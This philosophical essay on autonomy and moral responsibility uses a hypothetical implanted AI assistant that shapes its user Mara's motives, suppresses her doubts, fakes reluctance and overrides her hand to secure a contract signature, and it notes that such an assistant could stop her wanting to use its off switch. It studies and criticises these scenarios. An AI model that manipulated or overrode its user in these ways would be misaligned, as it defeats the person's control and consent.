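Some people will think the test is defective because Mara can't apply it to herself. Governing oneself is something a person does, and people usually know what they are doing. The test might also help others overrule her. Her brother, who wants to keep the house in the family, could claim that her willingness to sell would never survive undistorted reflection, and then dismiss any reply she made as a product of the distortion.

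However, people can be wrong about their own capacities in this way. A driver who has been awake for twenty hours may sincerely but wrongly conclude that she is fit to drive, because tiredness has impaired the judgment she uses to decide. Buss and Westlund note that on responsiveness-to-reasoning accounts a person can similarly be mistaken about whether she is really reasoning. If Mara counted as autonomous whenever she couldn't detect any interference, an assistant could preserve her autonomy by hiding it more thoroughly.

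So the test gives the correct result about doubt suppression, even though Mara can't confirm it by reflecting. The worry about her brother is a good reason to demand independent evidence from him, such as a record of what the implant did, but not to let her own verdict settle the matter. The test does seem flawed, though, in that it gives no clear answer about someone like Sally, whose values have changed so completely that it is unclear whose reflection should count.

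### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom agrees that manipulated people are not responsible for what they do, but he thinks this is because factors beyond their control causally determine their actions, not because their reasoning was bypassed. If determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, his explanation applies to everyone, however they acquired their values.

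He argues for this with four cases about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In each case Plum meets the conditions for responsibility proposed by leading compatibilists, who think that responsibility is possible in a deterministic world. Plum isn't acting out of character or from an irresistible desire, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, his deliberation responds to reasons, and he can regulate his behaviour by moral considerations.

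In the 2001 version of Case 1, a team of neuroscientists has created Plum and uses radio-like technology to produce each of his mental states, moment by moment. Fischer, Mele and others objected that such a person is hardly an agent. He resembles the woman whose neurologist chooses each of her thoughts. Pereboom therefore changed the case in 2014 so that the neuroscientists only press a button just before Plum begins to reason. This puts him in a strongly selfish frame of mind, which ensures that he will decide to kill White, and he would not have killed her otherwise.

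In Case 2, the neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not control him directly. In the circumstances he later meets, this programming leads him to kill White. In Case 3, Plum is an ordinary person whose family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In Case 4, he grew up in normal circumstances in a deterministic world, and he is exactly as selfish as in the earlier cases.

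Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible in the later one. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else whose actions are causally determined.

The 2014 version is much closer to Mara's situation. If her assistant made money matter more to her just as she began to consider the contract, it would do to her what the button does to Plum, even though it doesn't produce her every mental state. Pereboom defends the claim that Plum remains an agent by comparing him to a sports fan who hears that the home team has lost and reasons more selfishly for a while. The fan still acts intentionally, so Plum presumably does too.

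Determinism probably doesn't explain our reaction to Case 1, though. De Marco and Cyr describe a sweet woman called Paru, whose manipulators give her a killer's values in a world that isn't deterministic. Until the last moment, she might decide to kill one of her twin neighbours, decide to kill the other, or fall unconscious. She still doesn't seem responsible for the killing she commits. This suggests that manipulation is a problem in its own right, though a sceptic might take it to show that nobody is responsible in any world, deterministic or not.

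De Marco and Cyr also report a dilemma from the philosopher Stephen Kearns. If the manipulation removes Plum's responsibility, an ordinary person in a deterministic world differs from him in a way that matters. If it doesn't, Pereboom should be able to make Plum seem just as free of responsibility in a case without manipulation. Kearns offers several such cases, but they don't produce that reaction.

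### McKenna's reply: Plum may be responsible

Michael McKenna distinguishes soft-line replies, which point to a relevant difference between manipulated people and ordinary people in a deterministic world, from hard-line replies, which deny that manipulation removes responsibility. Soft-line replies look more attractive because they let us keep our reaction to Case 1. But in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (2012), McKenna argues that they usually just postpone the problem. If a philosopher names a condition that Plum fails to meet, Pereboom can rewrite the case so that Plum meets it. The only way to stop this would be to show that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free action, and McKenna sees no convincing way to show that.

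He therefore takes the hard line and goes through the cases in reverse. In Case 4, Plum is psychologically as rich as anyone we might meet. His moral development was normal, and he is capable of resentment and gratitude. He may feel remorse about killing White, or even take pride in it. The two sides disagree about whether such a person can be responsible in a deterministic world, so neither may assume the answer, and an open-minded inquirer should begin undecided. If Pereboom is right that the cases do not differ in any relevant way, she should remain undecided about Case 3, Case 2 and finally Case 1.

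McKenna claims only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1, and he concedes that Pereboom gains some intuitive advantage by starting there. This is a fair response to the way Pereboom argues, but anyone who feels sure about the button case and unsure about determinism has good reason to start with the button case.

Other hard-liners admit that manipulation makes some difference. McKenna himself suggested in 2004 that victims are as responsible as anyone else for what they do afterwards, but are responsible for fewer things, because they can't be responsible for the character they act from. Paul Russell argues that a victim may be responsible even though the manipulator has no standing to blame her. That seems sensible in Mara's case, since her assistant's designers could hardly blame her for selling her mother's house.

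### Buckareff's reply: Plum doesn't decide

Andrei Buckareff gives a soft-line reply in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025). He argues that Plum isn't exercising agency at all in Case 1, so the question of whether he acts freely doesn't arise.

The argument depends on a familiar problem in the philosophy of action called deviant causation. Many philosophers think that a movement is an intentional action if the person's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson showed why "in the right way" is needed with the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realises that he could loosen his grip. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire has caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he didn't let go on purpose.

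Another person's intention can also make the causation deviant. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and then chooses to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he intended, but the neurophysiologist decides whether it moves.

Buckareff argues that Case 1 has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White. The neuroscientists know this and intervene so that he makes it up the way they want. He starts the process, but they guide it, so it is wrong to say that he decides to kill her. The cases differ because nobody else guides his deliberation in Case 4. Determinism is irrelevant to this difference, because the neuroscientists would impair Plum's agency even if they only made his decision more likely.

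Buckareff compares two devices. One is a prosthesis that replaces damaged connections in Plum's brain so that he can decide, and the other is a computer that controls him as the neuroscientists did. The prosthesis doesn't undermine Plum's agency, because it works as a part of him, but the computer does because it carries out its designers' intentions.

This reply explains why the button differs from bad news about the home team. The news gives the fan something to respond to, and no one is using it to steer him towards a particular decision. But Buckareff's conclusion seems too strong. Plum considers whether to kill White, weighs what he stands to gain and chooses to do it. Someone who did this would normally count as acting intentionally, even if we thought another person had corrupted his reasoning. The reply is also limited, because Buckareff doesn't apply it to Case 2 or Case 3, and he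 finds McKenna's hard line attractive for cases of indirect manipulation. Pereboom could start his argument from Case 2, though Buckareff thinks it would then lose much of its force.

### Abilities that remain but don't show

Turyn (2026) offers a less drastic soft-line reply in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping masks its fragility by preventing it from breaking when dropped. Turyn argues that the neuroscientists similarly mask Plum's ability to decide based on reasons. He still has the ability, and it still contributes to his decision, but less than it would have without them.

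Plum does reach a decision, but on Turyn's view this doesn't show that his ability is working normally. Turyn compares him to a swimmer caught in a current that carries her down the river along the path she would have swum anyway. She can swim, but her swimming isn't what moves her down the river.

Masking comes in degrees. Thick bubble wrap, for example, protects a glass better than thin. Turyn thinks blame can diminish accordingly. You would probably blame a friend less for breaking a promise to collect you from the airport if she was suffering from depression than if she was well. But a mask doesn't excuse someone who is responsible for it. A paramedic who handcuffed himself to a streetlight so that he couldn't help is to blame for failing to save a dying man, but he wouldn't be if someone else had handcuffed him there.

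On this account, Plum is responsible in Case 2 because his creators gave him his abilities and nothing masks them afterwards. Many people will find that hard to accept. Bypassing theorists face a similar problem with people whose lives were planned by designers before they were born, since there was no one yet whose judgment the designers could bypass. Turyn's account still has an advantage over Buckareff's, because it allows that Plum makes a genuine decision and explains why that decision is less his own.

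### Applying the replies to Mara

McKenna's reply gives no reason to think that Mara is responsible for the signature under movement override, because he is defending people who act on their own desires, and her hand moves against her desires. Buckareff's reply is more informative if she wants to sign and the assistant, which would have got her signature anyway, moves her hand for her. The signature then matches her intention but still isn't her action. The Chicago muscle-stimulation system is closer to Buckareff's prosthesis, because the wearer asks for a movement, confirms it and can stop it.

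Motive shaping bypasses her judgment, so she doesn't govern herself in signing. She would also fail Christman's test if enough of her old outlook survived for her to object. McKenna's view leaves it unclear whether she is responsible. On Buckareff's argument, she doesn't really decide to sign if the assistant changes the weight of her reasons while she is considering the contract. But the argument doesn't apply if the assistant made the change last week and then left her alone, because that manipulation is indirect. It would be odd if her agency depended so heavily on a few days' difference, which is another reason to prefer an account that allows for degrees.

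Doubt suppression fits the usual definition of bypassing less neatly, because the definition covers attitudes that have been acquired or modified, and a doubt that never arises is neither. Turyn's account fits better. Mara can still recognise a bad clause and be troubled by it, but the assistant masks this ability, and the more it weakens the doubt, the less the decision is hers. If she had asked for an implant to calm her fear of flying, she would be responsible for that mask, but she didn't ask for one that would calm her about contracts. McKenna's reply is less help in holding Mara responsible, because he assumes that Plum can respond to reasons, and the assistant has impaired that capacity in Mara. For Buckareff, she doesn't decide to sign at all, because the assistant is steering her deliberation towards its own result.

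In the case of produced resistance, the false reluctance bypasses Mara's judgment. On the bypassing view, her signature is still autonomous if she signs for reasons she developed in the ordinary way. Buckareff can agree because the assistant isn't guiding her decision, and McKenna has no manipulated decision to defend. If the assistant has also shaped her motives or suppressed her real doubts, that interference reduces her autonomy.

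In standby override, Mara chooses to sign from motives that formed in the ordinary way, and nobody has steered her deliberation. Turyn explicitly distinguishes a mask that interferes with a decision from a mechanism that stands ready to intervene but plays no part in what happens. The case contains no manipulation for McKenna or Buckareff to respond to. On all of these accounts, she governs herself when she signs, even though the assistant would have stopped her from refusing.

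## The view that an unused power to override already takes autonomy away

If autonomy depends only on Mara's motives and reasoning, standby override gives her no grounds for complaint as long as she chooses to sign. Many people will still feel that she has lost something, and a well-known case about moral responsibility helps identify what it is.

### Jones and Black

Most philosophers once accepted that nobody is morally responsible for an action he couldn't have avoided. Frankfurt (1969) called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that it is false. When a hypnotist makes a man sing at a party, we excuse the man. But the hypnosis both causes the singing and makes it unavoidable, so we can't tell from this case which of the two excuses him. Frankfurt therefore looks for cases in which something makes an action unavoidable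 without causing it.

Frankfurt starts with a man called Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If terror makes Jones forget his earlier decision, the threat moves him to act, and he isn't responsible. But he might instead act on his earlier decision, even though the threat would have been enough to move him. Frankfurt thinks the threat then doesn't reduce Jones's responsibility. An opponent could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example to remove that possibility.

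In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather keep this hidden. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if he sees that Jones is going to decide differently. In that case, he would make Jones decide and act as he wants, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating Jones's brain directly. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

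Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. If Jones had stolen a colleague's wallet, he couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that Black would have made him steal it anyway, because Black had no influence on what he did. Mara signed because the terms suited her, so by the same reasoning she can't disown her signature when she finds out about the standby function.

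### A doubt that triggers the override

Black needs a way to tell what Jones is about to decide. In a footnote, Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always have twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. Defenders of the principle have used such signs to argue against Frankfurt. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the reply that Jones gives the sign himself and could avoid giving it, so he still has an alternative, if only a slight one. Philosophers call this alternative a "flicker of freedom", a phrase that comes from John Martin Fischer.

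Frankfurt accepts that it is "in a way up to" Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes. But Fischer and others object that this alternative is too slight to make anyone responsible. Stump (1999), in *Alternative Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, also rejects the flicker reply. She thinks it has to treat doing something on one's own as a separate action, so that Jones would have to steal the wallet and also perform the action of stealing it on his own. She argues that this is either confused or lets Frankfurt's defenders construct a new case in which Jones lacks even that alternative.

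These objections are convincing if the sign is a twitch, which Jones can't use for anything. *Igniting the flicker of freedom* (2007) challenges the view that the sign is too slight to matter, and changes Frankfurt's case so that Jones can monitor his own inclination, as Black does. Mara's sign would be her doubt about the clause, which is more useful than a twitch because, if she noticed it, she could reread the clause or phone a lawyer.

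How much of this she could do depends on when the assistant intervenes. If it intervenes at her first unease, she has no time to judge whether her doubt is justified, and it will sometimes override her when she would have signed anyway. If it waits until she has decided to refuse, she can think the matter through, but her conclusion won't affect whether she signs.

The doubt that would normally protect Mara from a bad contract now triggers the override. This is like wiring a building's fire alarm to lock the exits. People can come and go normally until there is a fire, but they have already lost their protection. The arrangement also affects careful people most, because the assistant would never overrule Mara if she never read the small print, and will do so more often the more thoroughly she checks herself. Self-monitoring requires that her objections can change what she does, so the assistant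 has disabled part of it before she objects to anything.

### The kindly master

Frankfurt admits that what Jones does "is not up to him", but thinks Jones is still responsible for it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think that being subject to such a power is itself a loss of freedom, even if the power is never used. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, told Persuasion that for the Romans, being free meant not having a boss. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases. The slave may go for years without anyone interfering with him, but he depends on his master's goodwill for everything he does.

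In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another's choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could sack a woman for her political opinions, but lets her speak, dominates her choice about what to say. In a passage that Hamilton (2025) quotes in *Digital Domination*, Pettit says freedom requires both open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no difficulty or penalty.

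Standby override is worse than having a kindly master in one respect. The master would let the slave go to the market if he wanted to, but the assistant wouldn't let Mara refuse. She is like someone reading happily in a room without knowing that the door is locked. That person isn't free to leave, even if Pettit's theory is wrong.

Suppose, in a milder case, that the manufacturer built the standby function into Mara's implant but left it switched off and has no plans to use it. Nothing would stop her from refusing to sign. On Pettit's view, the manufacturer still dominates her if it could turn the function on whenever it liked.

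The power to override Mara can make her less free even if she doesn't know about it. Pettit holds that a person who learns only afterwards that she was in somebody's power learns that she wasn't fully free at the time. He contrasts his view with that of Niko Kolodny, who considers subordination, or being set beneath another person, the more serious complaint. As Pettit reads Kolodny, people are subordinate to someone only if they recognize that person's greater power. A secret implant might therefore not subordinate Mara, so domination describes her situation better.

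### Autonomy over a whole life

Pettit writes about freedom, but Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, applies a similar idea to autonomy. He thinks a person is autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills. Others can subject her to their wills by leaving her no reasonable alternative or by changing her preferences, if she wouldn't endorse the interference if she knew about it. A woman who hires a hypnotist to help her stop smoking isn't subject to his will unless he also gives her a desire to buy his book.

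On Garnett's account, a gullible man who never happens to meet a swindler lacks autonomy, because only luck protects him. A shrewd woman may be highly autonomous even if someone tricks her once. Garnett is describing people's lives, not their individual actions, and he doesn't intend his account to settle whether someone entered a particular contract autonomously.

Garnett also explains why reflection matters. He imagines one school that teaches its pupils to question what they learn and another that trains them never to do so. The first school's pupils are more autonomous as adults, partly because their teachers had less control over what they would come to believe and do. Standby override takes away this benefit, because the assistant will get Mara's signature however unpredictably she revises her opinions.

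On Marina Oshana's relational account, autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with other people. According to Garnett, she combines social conditions with conditions on the person herself and lists seven requirements for an autonomous life. He finds her account attractive but objects that she relies mainly on intuitions about cases and so does not explain why the list contains exactly these seven.

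Garnett's single condition is simpler, but it doesn't easily explain why people without self-control lack autonomy when nobody else is involved. A man who can't stop washing his hands isn't subject to anyone's will. Garnett suggests that inner conflict may make a person easier for others to control, but that doesn't seem to be what is wrong with his situation. An account like Oshana's, with both kinds of condition, is more plausible for such cases.

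These accounts don't conflict with Frankfurt's verdict on Jones. Mara's responsibility for a signature depends on what led her to sign, while the autonomy of her life depends on what would happen, over many choices, if she chose differently. Suppose a woman's legal guardian can veto anything she does with her money. If she gives a month's savings to a neighbour in need and the guardian doesn't object, she deserves full credit for her kindness, but she isn't in charge of her money. Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) also separates the two ideas. He argues that even someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require control.

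So Frankfurt can be right that the signature is Mara's, and Pettit can be right that she is in someone else's power. How much autonomy she loses over her life depends on what the assistant can override. She has lost one important choice if its power ends with this sale, but if it also covers her friendships and medical care, she may not be running her own life, even if she does everything willingly.

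### Whether every possible interference dominates

One obvious objection to Pettit's view is that it makes everyone unfree. Mara's neighbours, for example, could surround her house and force her to sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports Keith Dowding's version of this objection, which he calls the coalition problem: some group of people could always stop a person from doing something. If that possibility were enough for domination, domination would be unavoidable, and it would make little sense to call it an injustice.

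Republicans reply by looking at what people are in a position to do. Students could drive their professor out of the lecture hall if they all rose at once, but no student has reason to expect the others to join in. In an expensive restaurant, the diners and staff can expect one another's support in throwing out a homeless man who has come in to use the toilet, so they have power over him before anyone acts. Mara's assistant is more like the diners and staff than the students, because it is already in her head and can override her without anyone else's cooperation.

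Pettit doesn't require complete protection, either. He asks whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to someone who could interfere with them. Laws do much to make this possible, and social norms can help. A neurologist who programs a patient's brain stimulator could misuse the settings, but she would risk prosecution and the loss of her licence, and the patient could see another doctor. She has some power over him, but much less than a master would. The manufacturer of Mara's implant would dominate her less if it faced similar penalties and she could find out what it had done.

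A more fundamental objection is that non-domination is just another name for security against interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces this objection to William Paley in 1785. If the manufacturer will almost certainly never switch on the standby function, Mara is nearly as secure as she would be without it. Republicans answer that a kind master is still a master, even if he is unlikely to interfere. They also describe a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. He is better off, but it would be odd to say he is becoming freer.

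This answer is especially persuasive when the standby function is on, because the assistant is then less likely to intervene the more Mara wants to sell. If her freedom depended only on the likelihood of interference, she could become freer by teaching herself to want only what the assistant would not override. She might do so without noticing if she learned from experience that she loses control of her hand when she doubts a contract.

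The answer is less persuasive when the function is off and likely to stay off. Mara can still complain that the manufacturer might turn it on later, but that is a minor complaint compared with being unable to refuse.

### A switch that Mara controls

Suppose Mara has a switch that turns the assistant off. Whether the switch removes the domination depends on what makes power arbitrary, and the encyclopedia's entry on republicanism gives two answers. Some republicans think power isn't arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it. The manufacturer could meet this standard by publishing exactly when the assistant will intervene and making it follow those rules. But a published rule that Mara may never refuse this buyer would do little to reassure her. Other republicans think the people subject to a power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly, and a switch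 could give Mara that control.

In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can keep her from drinking tonight however much she pleads, but his power isn't arbitrary because he has to answer to her. Mara could give an assistant similar instructions in advance, for instance to stop her from signing anything on the day she first reads it.

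To benefit from the switch, Mara has to know about the assistant, and she wouldn't notice a standby function that is never used. She also has to be able to use the switch safely. If the same implant prevented her seizures, turning it off could put her in hospital. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas argues that some AI systems that look fairly innocent dominate people whose basic liberties increasingly depend on AI. An implant that Mara doesn't dare to switch off would be an extreme case of such dependence.

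A more serious problem arises if the assistant can also shape Mara's motives or suppress her doubts. When she reaches for the switch, the assistant could make her feel that everything is fine, so she leaves it on. Garnett's account can deal with this. He counts a person's endorsement of an influence only if the endorsement isn't itself a product of earlier subjection, so Mara's contentment doesn't amount to permission.

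Pettit's account is less clear. His forms of interference include manipulating someone's understanding of an option, which would cover an assistant that made Mara misunderstand what the switch does. They less clearly cover an assistant that leaves her understanding intact but makes her care less about being in someone's power. Garnett thinks the republican tradition has concentrated on coercion and given too little attention to subtler psychological manipulation, and this case supports his view.

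If an unused power to override already takes autonomy away, an off switch frees Mara only if the assistant can't control whether she wants to press it. If the manufacturer could make the assistant take away that wish whenever she reached for the switch, she could turn the assistant off only with the manufacturer's permission, even if the manufacturer never used this power. She would still be in the position of the kindly master's slave.

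Engineers could try to meet this condition by making the assistant shut down for one week each month and restart only if Mara asked for it during that week. She could then have the doubts it had been suppressing. But the week off wouldn't help if the assistant had permanently changed what she cares about. She could also give her brother a second switch, though he would then have power over her, and she would need a way to hold him to her instructions.

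### Who dominates Mara

If the manufacturer can change the assistant's aims remotely, the manufacturer dominates Mara through the assistant. Pettit accepts that a collective agent, such as a company, can dominate someone. It is harder to say whether an AI system could itself dominate someone.

Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't be dominating agents because they have no wills or intentions. They think automated government could reduce domination under the right conditions, because it would leave less to officials' discretion and moods. But they recognise that an algorithm can transmit the will of its creators. If a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan, for example, customers must be able to challenge its decisions.

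Hamilton thinks this is compatible with his own view that advertising and social media algorithms, and the companies that develop them, already dominate their users. One of his examples is a man shopping for an engagement ring who has to hide his browsing so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Targeting advertisements is a far weaker power than controlling someone's hand, but the man still changes his behaviour because of what the system could do.

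Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, extends the worry beyond online platforms to AI in areas such as healthcare. She defines domination as living under an agent's uncontrolled power, so domination requires an agent. Suppose the manufacturer goes bankrupt and nobody can reach the controls of Mara's assistant, but it keeps watching for refusals. On the usual republican view, only something that can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires can dominate anyone, and Pettit adds that it must be aware of its power. A simple trigger like the one in an epilepsy implant does not meet these conditions. An assistant that predicts Mara's decisions and selects a way to change them comes closer, but it is doubtful whether even this assistant has beliefs, desires and awareness.

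Suppose the implant has an undiscovered flaw that would let anyone take control of Mara's hand. Under the awareness requirement, nobody dominates her yet, but if a hacker in another country finds the flaw, she becomes less free at that moment, even if he never uses it. Pettit can defend this by saying that the hacker couldn't have interfered deliberately until he knew how.

Some philosophers think a system can dominate people even when no particular agent does. The encyclopedia's entry on domination describes workplaces where algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall short, and the workers typically have no way to object. Republican theorists like Pettit and Lovett reply that people dominate one another through such systems. This is a good reply in the case of a warehouse, because its owners chose the algorithm and can replace it.

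It helps less with Mara's abandoned assistant. If nobody controls the assistant and it isn't an agent, these republicans have to class it with disease and bad weather, which harm people without dominating them. Yet her refusal would fail just as surely as it would have when the manufacturer was in charge. Having no dominator leaves her with nobody to hold to account and doesn't restore her ability to refuse.

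## The view that the system can be part of the person's own agency

Mara can complain about the manufacturer, and perhaps about the assistant, because they are separate from her. She can't complain in the same way about her own brain, although it also gives her feelings she didn't choose and sometimes stops her from doing what she has decided to do. If the assistant could become part of her as her brain is, she might be governing herself when it intervenes.

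The idea is most plausible when the person welcomes the help. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine a student with epilepsy whose implant detects signs of a possible seizure. When he has studied for too long, it stimulates his brain to give him a strong urge to rest. When a room is too noisy, it makes him instinctively look for a quieter one. He finds these urges hard to resist, but he wants to avoid seizures and would sometimes ignore a gentler reminder. Fewer seizures also leave him freer to do other things he cares about. Kiener and Douglas plausibly conclude that the implant promotes his autonomy overall, even though it shapes his motives without going through his reasoning.

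### Minds that extend into devices

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's mind can extend beyond her body. An argument of this kind depends on what a thing does, regardless of where it is. Suppose a man with a failing memory writes his friends' addresses in a notebook, which he always carries and trusts without question. When he wants to visit someone, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. If we would call the address a memory when it is in his brain, it seems arbitrary to deny that it can be part of his mind when it is on paper.

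An implant looks like an even better candidate, since its user doesn't have to look anything up. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) consider a similar argument about agency, which compares an implant that helps to produce many of a person's mental states to the visual cortex, which supplies what she sees. They cite the philosopher Walter Glannon, who thinks sharing control of one's behaviour with a device is not fundamentally different from sharing it with the unconscious processes of a normal brain.

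Glannon's comparison is fair, since people don't choose which thoughts occur to them. But something can be part of a person without being part of how she governs herself. A compulsive hand-washer's urge comes from his own brain, yet he doesn't control his washing. Even if the assistant were as much a part of Mara as her memory is, it might be part of her in the way a compulsion would be.

A stricter test exists for movements that people make through machines. Noland Arbaugh, the first patient to receive a Neuralink brain implant, can move a chess piece on a screen using only neural signals. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* applies two conditions from Alfred Mele's theory of intentional action to such cases. The user's intention must accurately represent the movement, and she must have control over how it unfolds. Mara's signature meets neither condition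 if the assistant writes her name against her decision, and only the first if she wants to sign and the assistant moves her hand for her.

### One agent or two

Whether a device is a separate agent matters because people normally hold rights against others, not against themselves. Tesink and colleagues ask whether a closed-loop implant could infringe its user's right not to have her mind interfered with. They assume that a device can be a moral agent in a minimal sense if it acts without another agent controlling it, interacts with its surroundings and adapts. They admit that this is controversial, because many philosophers think moral agency requires consciousness, and they don't claim that anyone could blame the device.

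In the main example, patient X agrees to an implant that will learn to treat her depression. The doctors explain that it will adapt over time and influence the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After several months, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and begins to stimulate her brain's dopamine reward circuits instead. The episode passes, but she feels a drug-like euphoria, becomes impulsive and has less self-control.

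If X and the device are two agents, the device has interfered with her much as another person might, and it may have infringed her rights. If they are one agent, the euphoria infringes her rights no more than an unwanted memory would. Tesink and colleagues also consider a hybrid view, on which X and the device sometimes act together and sometimes separately, so the answer depends on which they were doing when the euphoria began. But people who act together usually have to be aware of each other's intentions, and X cannot know what an opaque algorithm is about to do.

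Tesink and colleagues don't choose between these views. They conclude that we can't decide whether the device infringed X's rights until we know how many agents there are. But the one-agent view is worrying because it is most tempting when a device plays a large part in producing someone's mental states, so X would lose her grounds for complaint just as the device took over more of her mind. On this view, a doctor who knowingly left the device running might be negligent, but he wouldn't be complicit in a wrong, because no separate agent would have committed one.

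So whether a device is part of a person's self-government can't depend on how much it contributes. A better test is whether its contributions are subject to her judgment. The student's implant does fairly well on this test because it serves a goal he had before and still has. The assistant that tries to get Mara's signature does badly, however closely engineers have integrated it with her brain, and its manufacturer would remain separate from her even if the assistant were part of her.

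### Help with carrying out one's intentions

Relational accounts of agency offer a more promising way to include a device in a person's agency. Goering, Brown and Klein (2021), in *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, treat agency as central to several things people fear losing to implants, including autonomy. In a passage that Tesink and colleagues quote, Goering and colleagues say that agency often involves "receiving uptake for one's intentions" and having help to enact them. For example, a woman whose speech is slurred after a stroke can order dinner if the waiter is patient and her husband repeats what she says. The order is still hers even though she couldn't have placed it alone. Goering and colleagues suggest that people might learn to see an implant as a "supportive helper" of this kind.

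The husband helps because he starts from what his wife wants. Under movement override, the assistant does the reverse. Under standby override, it is like a husband who repeats the order only if he approves of the dish. Motive shaping is harder to assess because the assistant could give Mara the intention to sign and then leave her free to carry it out. A relational account must therefore also consider where the intention came from.

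In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) distinguishes three kinds of autonomy to work out which tasks a person can safely hand over to a system. A system has operational autonomy if it selects the means to a goal, as driver-assistance systems do. It has strategic autonomy if it can also adjust or rank goals within limits, as a self-driving car does when it takes a detour to avoid traffic. Moral autonomy requires recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting, which Richter thinks no technological system can do.

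On this view, a patient can delegate operational and strategic tasks as long as her autonomy doesn't suffer. For example, an implant that restores a man's speech may work out how to produce the words he wants. Delegation becomes a problem if the system changes or ranks goals in ways that the patient can't understand, assess, challenge or interrupt. The Chicago muscle-stimulation system chooses how to open a window for someone who wants it open, whereas Mara's assistant has chosen the goal, and she can't challenge it.

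### Alex, Betty and Carl

If a device can support someone's agency, it might do so even when another person operates it without permission. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) consider this possibility in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*. Brainjacking means taking unauthorised control of someone's brain implant. Pugh and colleagues knew of no such attack on a deep brain stimulator, but they point to documented attacks on insulin pumps and pacemakers.

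They divide autonomy into two dimensions. Decisional autonomy is making decisions in light of one's own desires and plans, while practical autonomy is being able to act on them. When the assistant moves Mara's hand against her will, she keeps her decisional autonomy but loses her practical autonomy.

Alex, who has Parkinson's disease, is in a similar position. Stimulation helps him move until an attacker gains control of his device and can switch it off. He can still decide what to do, but he may not be able to do it. The attacker could also harm him by switching the device on when he had refused stimulation, because being able to move more easily wouldn't make up for having his refusal ignored. Pugh and colleagues compare him to a patient who turns down painkillers because she would rather be in pain than delirious.

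Betty has severe anorexia and agreed to stimulation, which seems to help her eat. She later becomes reluctant to continue because she sees her anorexia as part of who she is. Her parents consider taking control of the device. Suppose they did, and Betty on reflection endorsed her new desire to eat. She would be autonomous in eating on a view like Frankfurt's, but might not be on a view like Christman's if she would object to how she acquired the desire. The stimulation might also make her more competent to decide, if illness had distorted her values. But if her parents should respect what she wants without stimulation, taking control would seriously violate her freedom to act on it.

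Pugh and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a man who agrees to an implant on the understanding that only he will operate it. Someone else then uses it to strengthen his control over an impulse. This makes him better able to make his own decisions in the moment, but if he never regarded the impulse as alien, it also prevents him from living as he wants.

The distinction explains how one intervention can both help and harm the same person, but it doesn't justify intervention by Betty's parents. They might be right to intervene if her life were in danger, but they would then be protecting her, and it would be misleading to describe this as Betty governing herself.

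Carl has Parkinson's disease too, but stimulation makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. An attacker turns it on while he is running errands, and he sexually harasses someone. The police soon learn about the hack, but Carl doesn't feel very different with the device off, and he starts to wonder whether he can ever be responsible for what he does. Pugh and colleagues think part of the harm is that someone could take control of him at any time, which republican philosophers would call domination. If such attacks became common and difficult to detect, people with implants would also find it hard to take responsibility for their future actions.

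### Binding one's later self

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast of his ship so that he could hear the Sirens' song without swimming to his death. In a Ulysses contract, a person similarly binds her later self. Such contracts are the strongest case for the view that an override can be part of a person's self-government, because the ropes hold Ulysses to his own earlier decision when he wants to break free.

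Pugh and colleagues discuss a real patient who faced such a choice. He would have been bedridden for the rest of his life without stimulation, but he became manic on it, and the mania didn't respond to treatment. While he was competent, his doctors asked him to choose between staying in bed and continuing stimulation in a psychiatric ward, where he could move. He chose stimulation. He gave up much of his local autonomy, which concerns particular decisions, but arguably gained global autonomy, the ability to pursue his chosen ends over time, because being physically active mattered most to him.

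Mara's instruction to stop her from signing anything on the day she first reads it works the same way. If a salesman wears her down and she reaches for the pen, the assistant freezes her hand. This is movement override, but the assistant is enforcing her own decision.

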